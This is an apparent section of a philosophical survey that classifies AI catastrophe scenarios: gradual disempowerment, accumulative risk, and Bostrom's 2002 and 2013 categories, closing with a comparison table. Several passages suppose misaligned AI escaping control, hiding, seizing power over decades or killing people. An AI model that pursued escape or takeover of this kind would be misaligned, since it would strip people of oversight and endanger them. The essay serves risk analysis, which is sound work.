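Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilization without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI plotting against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people in order to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

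In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose business to those that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make them easier to replace.

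Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and guarded by AI could ignore its citizens with even less risk.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. A belief that ruined the people who held it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. That limit would be weaker if AI systems produced most ideas and passed them on to one another.

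Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since the more value people forgo by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it.

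Another possible remedy is for people to own the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that English landowners held a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning that ownership may not preserve influence, but the landowners did not starve as a result of losing theirs.

This difference matters for classifying the scenario. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose that people's income starts at 90 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the part that serves only AI systems grows by 15 per cent. After thirty years, people are 2.4 times richer but have only a quarter of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

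### Where gradual disempowerment belongs

Some losses of influence can be reversed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, distinguishes the structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe from disempowerment in particular conversations, which may leave a user with distorted beliefs. A user can recover from a bad conversation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to restore it. People who let AI draft their laws but could still repeal them would not count as permanently disempowered. The test is good, but it will be hard to apply in time, because an unused power to repeal laws looks much the same as one that no longer works.

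If the loss is permanent, the placement depends on how people live afterwards and on whether the AI systems count as a posthuman civilization:

- If people live on much as they do now, comfortable but powerless, and the AI systems do not count, the result is a crunch.
- If AI-driven medicine gives people very long lives and greater abilities but they have almost no say in how to use them, it may be a shriek.
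- If the AI systems do count, and their civilization begins well and then decays, it is a whimper.
- If ordinary people slowly die out because they can't afford to live, and the AI systems do not count, none of the four definitions clearly applies.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's evolutionary whimper as earlier work on the same problem. They are right about the mechanism, since in both cases competition removes whatever gives no competitive advantage. But people could lose control before any posthuman civilization had arisen, as in Hendrycks's story about competing AI systems. In its most natural version, gradual disempowerment therefore ends in a crunch, even though it is caused by the kind of competition that Bostrom described as leading to a whimper.

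It may also be less gradual than the name suggests. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Andrew Critch gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The process could reasonably count as a bang if it led to extinction within a decade or two, but not if it took three centuries.

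Other writers avoid the difficulty by classifying scenarios by cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists the erosion of control separately from someone deliberately releasing a powerful system and from automated AI research outrunning its safeguards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity losing control as many local, often sensible decisions to delegate add up. Both descriptions fit the scenario whether or not anyone becomes posthuman, but neither specifies how it ends.

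### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also builds up slowly, as many lesser harms weaken society, but it ends when some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. In an example set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of all wealth. Fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices.

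None of this would end civilization by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and people no longer trust anyone enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the 2002 scheme, this is a crunch if some people survive but never recover, and a bang if no one survives. The disaster can still count as sudden after decades of weakening, just as a nuclear war would after a forty-year arms race.

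Society's systems break in the 2040 example, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may work better than ever but no longer serve people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control", which it describes as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. Its definition includes a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, but its worked example, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive, could happen without one.

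Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. For example, COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but because economies recovered, it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, as it must be for a disaster to count as existential.

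A second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible, but it does not show that the monitoring would work, and the paper leaves open how to recognise a critical threshold in advance.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that the accounts rely too heavily on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Their feedback loops only make things worse, although people who dislike what is happening can organise, change the law or refuse to use a technology. The historian Alex Roland compares technology to an open door, which people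 still have to decide to walk through.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure in one system would weaken resistance in the others. Kasirzadeh includes riots and resistance to surveillance, and the graph of accumulative risk has dips for temporary recoveries. Still, Jedlička is right that neither paper examines what successful opposition would look like.

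*Memetic Capture* (2026) contains a possible reply. People can recognise that they have lost a job or a vote, but if AI gradually changes what they want, they may not feel that they have lost anything, and so have no reason to resist. This could explain why opposition never comes, but it is hard to test, because people who seem contented might have been changed in this way or might simply be contented. The danger is not fully hidden at present, since people are arguing about it in public.

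Resistance could also change how the disaster is classified without preventing it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by people's expectations of transformative AI, whether or not it has arrived. If fear of losing control led to a war that killed everyone, a process that began as gradual disempowerment would end as a bang.

### Bostrom, Ord and the decisive moment

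Kasirzadeh presents Bostrom as a representative of the conventional view, in which existential risk from AI is decisive. As evidence from 2002, Kasirzadeh quotes entry 4.4, which does describe a decisive risk. Kasirzadeh adds that not everyone who writes about AI risk takes this view, but the paper's examples of other approaches all date from 2022 or later.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an entire category of existential risk by gradual loss, listed competition among uploads and machines first in it, and warned that near-term choices might commit us to that outcome. He therefore can't have thought that all existential risk from AI was abrupt, and it is wrong to describe the whole paper that way.

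But entry 7.1 is not an accumulative risk in Kasirzadeh's sense either, because it has no series of social harms, no loss of resilience and no trigger. The closest match in the 2002 paper is entry 5.1, in which people use up the easily available coal, oil and ores and then can't rebuild their technology after some other cataclysm destroys it. Bostrom therefore already had the idea of a slow weakening followed by a shock, but he did not apply it to AI, so Kasirzadeh's scenario added something new.

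The other representative is the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where we failed, and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. This follows fairly naturally from his definition, because people can recover from any number of bad events as long as their potential survives, and they can lose that potential only once.

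Kasirzadeh takes this to mean a sudden cataclysm, but Ord's argument doesn't require one. In terms of the four speeds, his decisive moment is lock-in, which may be quiet and come long before the harm. It could be the day a legislature gives up a power it never regains. Ord also contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change, which he calls "a gradual, continuous process", so he knew that dangers can build up slowly.

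A better objection to Ord is that there may be no single moment when humanity loses its potential. Suppose that humanity's chance of regaining control falls by two percentage points a year for 49 years, from 99 per cent to 1. Humanity's potential is practically gone by the end, but no year is much worse than the others. We could choose the year when the chance falls below half, but that would only be a convention.

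### What the distinction is useful for

The philosopher Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's account of how humanity might survive AI. On their model, any one of four things would be enough: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, people ban dangerous research, AI has goals that leave us alive, or we can detect and stop every dangerous system. Vredenburgh replies that a technical limit on AI would not protect us from accumulative risk, which can come from using quite limited AI everywhere.

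Accidents may also give too little warning. Cappelen and colleagues hoped that a serious accident would persuade people to support a ban, but a connected system can absorb shocks until it is close to a tipping point. Before the financial crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, and a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests central banks now use to find out what a sudden shock would do before one happens.

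The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid options with a high enough chance of very serious harm, has a similar weakness. The result of applying it depends on whether they judge each use of AI separately or all uses together. If each of 1,000 uses independently adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a regulator might reasonably approve any one of them, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent.

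Vredenburgh also redefines "decisive" risks as those that come from agents who act intentionally and have central control, with nuclear war as the example. But Bostrom pointed out that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war, which would be just as sudden even though nobody intended it. The new definition ties speed to agency, as most of the 2002 AI entries do, so a fast collapse with nobody in charge has no clear place.

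### The 2013 classes

In his 2013 revision, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom replaced the four categories with classes based on technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it. It may collapse and not recover, keep collapsing, or level off.
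- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is terribly and permanently flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

These correspond roughly to bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but not all the AI scenarios stay where they were.

A superintelligence that kills everyone before humanity reaches technological maturity falls under human extinction. The name of this class only partly resolves the earlier doubt about whether the machine counts as a survivor, because the 2013 definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh quotes, still refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization is a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds. A paperclip machine that went on to master every possible technology would fit that description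 fairly well.

The transcending upload and a flawed superintelligence that keeps people alive are both flawed realizations if their worlds reach technological maturity. If either ruler freezes technology before then, the result is permanent stagnation.

Evolutionary competition, the first of the whimpers, moves the furthest. Bostrom puts harmful competition among machine intelligences under flawed realization, in a subclass for civilizations that begin well but are bound to decay. He gives Hanson's colonization race as another example. He reserves subsequent ruination, where a reader might expect to find a former whimper, for civilizations that had good prospects and lost them later. He says we needn't worry about that class in practice, because all we can do now is reach maturity in good shape. In effect, he now sorts slow losses by when people could still have prevented them.

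The new definitions do not depend on whether a catastrophe is sudden or gradual, which solves several problems. If humanity dies out over a thousand years without reaching technological maturity, that now clearly counts as human extinction. The category of an alien conquest no longer depends on how widely the victims are spread through space. Gradual disempowerment is also easier to place, since an economy run by AI would probably reach technological maturity whether or not anyone in it counted as posthuman. If people survived without influence, the result would usually be a flawed realization. One can still ask whether "humanity" has reached maturity when only its machines understand the technology.

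The drawback is that the 2013 classes don't show how long people would have to respond. An upload that takes over in a week and a competition that lasts for centuries are both flawed realizations, but they need very different precautions. The old definition of a whimper also made clear that a loss could be gradual and still be existential. Someone who learned only the 2013 classes could more easily miss this, so anyone who uses them to plan should also record the four speeds.

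The scheme was still not neutral about values after technological maturity replaced posthumanity. A peaceful society that chose to stop developing forever would have counted as a crunch in 2002 and as permanent stagnation in 2013.

### Sorting by stage of AI development

Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause them. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks. Young AI is somewhat more capable than most humans and has begun to improve itself, while mature AI has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it. The causes include human error, human malice, an AI with the wrong goals, and the interaction of many agents.

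They chose these headings for practical reasons. The AI's power indicates roughly how much time there is to prepare, and the source of the harm indicates whom to restrain. If the danger comes from many agents competing, regulating any one of them won't help.

One of Bostrom's entries can correspond to several of theirs. A superintelligence with faulty goals might kill people during its rebellion because they stand in its way, cause a disaster to escape, or use human bodies as material while it is still hidden. If it kills people only once it rules the Earth, it is the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom would count all of these as bangs if everyone dies, but researchers would have to look for them at different times and in different places.

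The scheme also includes a danger that the 2002 list omits. A mature AI that runs the world might stop working because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem it can't solve, and everyone who depended on it could die. The authors think this is unlikely. In the 2002 scheme it would be a bang, even if it ended a flourishing posthuman civilization, because the extinction would be sudden. Under the 2013 classes it would be subsequent ruination, unless the fault had doomed the civilization from the start.

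The scheme is an unsuitable replacement for Bostrom's for two reasons. It covers only human extinction and the end of civilization, so it excludes most shrieks. It also has no category for gradual disempowerment in which people stay rich but lose their influence, although "ascending non-human economy" and "robots replace humans" are similar.

Its timetable is also out of date, though the order of the stages may still be useful. Turchin and Denkenberger relied on a 2017 survey that gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. They expected AI to begin improving itself at about that level, but companies already use AI to speed up the development of better AI.

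The table applies each scheme to the same scenarios. Many placements are inferred from the definitions, since most authors did not discuss one another's cases. In the last column, "left out" means the scenario ends neither humanity nor civilization.

| Scenario | 2002 category | 2013 class | Decisive or accumulative | Stage of AI and source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with faulty goals kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Decisive | Young or mature AI; wrong goals |
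| One upload takes over and keeps others from uploading | Shriek | Flawed realization | Decisive | Left out |
| Competition erodes a posthuman civilization | Whimper | Flawed realization if it was bound to happen; otherwise subsequent ruination | Neither: gradual, with no final collapse | Left out unless civilization ends |
| A patient machine takes control over decades and keeps people as they are | Shriek if the machine counts as posthumanity; otherwise crunch | Flawed realization, or permanent stagnation if technology stops | Decisive only if the final seizure is abrupt | Left out |
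| Interacting systems fail quickly and survivors never rebuild | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Accumulative if earlier harms had weakened society; otherwise unclear | Narrow AI; many agents |
| People stay alive but permanently lose their influence | Usually crunch; shriek or whimper if a posthuman civilization exists | Usually flawed realization | Neither: gradual, with no trigger needed | Left out |
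| People lose their influence and die out over centuries | No clear place | Human extinction | Neither: gradual, with no trigger needed | Human-level AI; many agents |
| Many social harms build up and a cyberattack causes a permanent collapse | Crunch, or bang if nobody survives | Permanent stagnation or human extinction | Accumulative | Mostly narrow AI; several sources |
| An AI that runs a flourishing posthuman world stops, and everyone dies | Bang | Subsequent ruination, or flawed realization if the fault was there from the start | Decisive | Mature AI; its own errors |
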